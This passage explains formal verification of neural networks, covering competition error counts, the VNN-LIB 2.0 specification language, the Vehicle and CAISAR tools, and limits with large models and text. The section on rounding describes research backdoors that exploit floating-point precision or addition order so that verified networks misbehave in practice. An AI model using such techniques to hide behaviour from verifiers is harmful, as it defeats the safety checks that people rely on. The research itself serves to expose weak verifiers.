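Solvers earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. In the main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 955 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, one for α,β-CROWN, and none for Vibecheck or PyRAT. Agate's developer traces many of its errors to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

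These counts may miss some errors, because a false proof is usually discovered only if another program finds a real counterexample. On the vision transformers, for example, the program ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. ACT received full points because nobody found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had removed most queries with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers. False counterexamples are easy to detect by running the network. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the query exactly. They allow a discrepancy of 0.0001 in the outputs, but a counterexample that needs this allowance cannot refute another program's proof.

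Two benchmarks are designed to expose wrong answers. One uses 3-SAT queries whose answers are known in advance, and SuperSimple got 14 of them wrong. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. It exposed eight errors by NeuralSAT and the only error by α,β-CROWN. The organisers eventually want solvers to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

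### Two copies of one network

Monotonicity, equal treatment and global robustness compare F at two unknown inputs. VNN-LIB 1.0 could refer to only one network with one input and one output, so users had to merge two copies into a single larger network before verification. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, remove this restriction. A query for a violation of monotonicity by the example network is now

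```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  A real [1])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network g (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  C real [1])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

The query is unsatisfiable because the ramp never goes down. To check equal treatment, one asserts that the protected feature is 0 in one copy and 1 in the other, that the remaining features are equal, and that the decisions differ. Even a nested term such as F(F(x)) can be translated, by asserting that the second copy's input equals the first copy's output.

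The `equal-to` declaration also lets the solver reuse bounds from one copy for the other. But separate bounds on the two outputs are often too weak to prove monotonicity. Between −1 and 2, any linear upper bound on f(A) and linear lower bound on f(C) leave a gap, so they cannot rule out f(A) > f(C) when A = C. The solver must split until the gap disappears or bound the difference between the copies directly. PyRAT's developers credit its results on such queries to representations that track relations between inputs and networks.

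The 2026 competition had two benchmarks of this kind, both with ACAS Xu networks and a limit of about 100 seconds per query. In the monotonicity benchmark, all 50 queries had counterexamples and four programs each found all of them, which is weaker evidence than 50 proofs would be. The other benchmark compares pairs of networks with the same structure, and only four programs scored on it. α,β-CROWN produced 46 proofs and four counterexamples. A main-track benchmark with networks for databases and video streaming also includes monotonicity queries, in a form that fits the older version of the language. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in that benchmark.

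VNN-LIB 2.0 has a formal grammar and semantics, which Roy and colleagues formalized in the proof assistant Agda. It allows products of variables, so in principle it covers existential queries outside the linear fragment. It can also refer to values inside the network, which FO(R, F) cannot. Solvers still differ in how much of the language they support, and *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* describes named subsets for reporting what a solver supports. Every main-track benchmark in 2026 came in both the old and new versions of VNN-LIB, and solvers could use the old one.

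### Alternating quantifiers

VNN-LIB 2.0 cannot express ∃x ∀y. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that many specifications don't need it, such as the requirement that no two different inputs produce the same output. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) analyses the complexity of questions with one quantifier over perturbations and another over inputs, such as whether a single perturbation changes the decision on every input in some region. No published solver appears to answer such queries directly on networks of realistic size.

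For some of them, a series of simpler queries is enough. For example, repeated halving finds the distance to the nearest counterfactual. For the example network, with input 0 and a desired output of at least 0.9, a solver finds a counterfactual within distance 1, none within 1/2, 3/4 or 7/8, and one within 15/16. After twenty such queries, the distance is known to within a millionth. This works because there is a single unknown distance to search over. Limits at infinity do not reduce to one such search, and solvers usually need bounds on every input.

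General quantifier-elimination programs accept any formula of FO(R), so they could in principle handle a network once a formula for it replaces F. *A Variant of Non-uniform Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition for Real Quantifier Elimination* (2025) tests a recent program of this kind on standard collections of algebra problems, with 60 seconds and 4 GB of memory per formula. There seem to be no published measurements of such programs on trained networks, and one likely reason is the number of variables. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 hidden units, so a formula with one variable per unit has at least 305 variables. Collins's worst-case bound then contains a factor of 2^(2⁶¹⁸). Actual running times can be far below that bound, but the solvers that can handle ACAS Xu rely on the formula having only one kind of quantifier.

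### Vehicle and CAISAR

Two specification languages let users write queries in a form closer to FO(R, F). In *Vehicle* (2024), Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues give the example of a car that a network steers along a straight road in a changing crosswind. The network receives the current and previous readings of a position sensor, x and y, and returns a change in velocity. The specification is

∀x ∀y (|x| ≤ 3.25 ∧ |y| ≤ 3.25 → |F(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25).

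Vehicle's notation is similar, with an explicit `forall`. The user writes distances in metres, although the network takes inputs rescaled to between 0 and 1. Vehicle converts the limits of −3.25 and 3.25 metres to 0.09375 and 0.90625, negates the formula and generates the queries for Marabou. The Vehicle manual explains that solvers' query formats often do not support "or", so one property can require many queries.

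Daggitt and colleagues then use the result as a lemma in Agda to prove by induction that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. The proof covers any number of time steps, which a single formula of FO(R, F) with a fixed number of occurrences of F does not. The controller has only three layers, but an earlier paper, *Vehicle* (2022), describes a similar proof for a system whose controller has 20,000 nodes. Proof assistants without a separate solver have handled networks of only a few hundred neurons.

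A user can write alternating quantifiers or products of variables in Vehicle, but the compiler currently returns an error for them when it generates queries for Marabou.

CAISAR is based on WhyML, a language for specifying and verifying ordinary programs. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) includes a specification in which the perturbed output of one network is the input of another, and a second that requires two networks to agree within a tolerance δ. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, CAISAR works with many more solvers than Vehicle, but Vehicle's type system can catch mistakes such as mismatched input sizes before verification starts. Both tools can apply a specification to every example in a data set without writing the data into the formula.

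### Real numbers and rounded numbers

FO(R, F) treats a network as a function on the real numbers, but computers round the results of arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers just below 2²⁵ are 2 apart, so 2²⁵ − 1 rounds to 2²⁵. On input x = 2²⁵, both hidden units of the example network then output 2²⁵, and the network returns 0 instead of 1. The sentence ∀x (x ≥ 1 → F(x) = 1) is therefore true of f but false of the program that runs the network in 32-bit arithmetic.

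Inputs above 33 million are unusual, but an attacker can choose weights that produce the same effect on ordinary inputs. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) added a neuron that calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ to a network that classifies handwritten digits. Evaluated from left to right, the result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. This value determines whether the rest of the network behaves normally. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

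Other versions behave differently depending on the order of additions, which can vary with the hardware, the software and the number of inputs processed together. On the same graphics processor and with the same software, one network's accuracy was 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in groups of ten.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on these networks, including β-CROWN, a core part of α,β-CROWN. All ten found the easiest of the three backdoors that depend on the order of additions, but missed the hardest of the three and the backdoor that depends on precision. The hardest order-dependent backdoor never activated in any environment Szász and colleagues tried, but they argue that a verifier should still allow for it, since users rarely know the order of additions. The verifiers' results may still be correct for the real-valued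 function, but the computer runs a different function.

These backdoors were built deliberately, so they do not show how often rounding matters in ordinary networks. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) cites evidence that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs. It therefore verifies the C code that runs the network, and tests software verifiers on 912 such tasks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) looks for certificates that account for rounding. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a query that declares its numbers as `float32` concerns 32-bit arithmetic, while one that declares them as `real` permits the solver to ignore rounding.

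Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that avoids the problem. They expect that one would need strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed and known order of operations. A limit on the total rounding error would also be enough if the proved bound clears the threshold by a wide enough margin. The outputs of the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of a backdoored network differ by far more than such a limit for an ordinary network would allow.

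### Large models, images and text

The largest network in the 2026 competition, VGG-16, dates from 2014. Leading language models have thousands of times as many parameters, hundreds of billions or more. Their transformer architecture also makes them harder to verify. The competition's vision transformers have at most three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, to make verification easier. α,β-CROWN still left more than a third of the queries about these transformers unsettled.

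A larger solver would still need a specification. Engineers who designed the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance software, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds, wrote its original properties. One property forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Nobody has a comparable formula for all images of a pedestrian. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that users instead take small regions around the images in a data set, so a script generates the formula from an existing image, its label and a chosen radius. A proof for one region does not apply to a new photograph outside it.

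Some benchmarks use a second network to describe more realistic changes. In one, a generative network shears a handwritten digit by varying amounts, and the solver checks the generator and classifier together. A proof then covers every image the generator produces, but not every sheared digit a person might write.

For text, the safeNLP benchmark starts with sentences such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. Its designers altered characters and words and had a language model rephrase the sentences. Another model turned all the variants into lists of numbers, and the smallest 30-dimensional box containing these lists became the input region. The solver checked whether a small classifier gave the same answer throughout the box. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes and proved the other 418. A counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond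 to any actual sentence. A proof may not cover a paraphrase that nobody generated, because the paraphrase may lie outside the box. The model that turns sentences into numbers is not part of the verified network.
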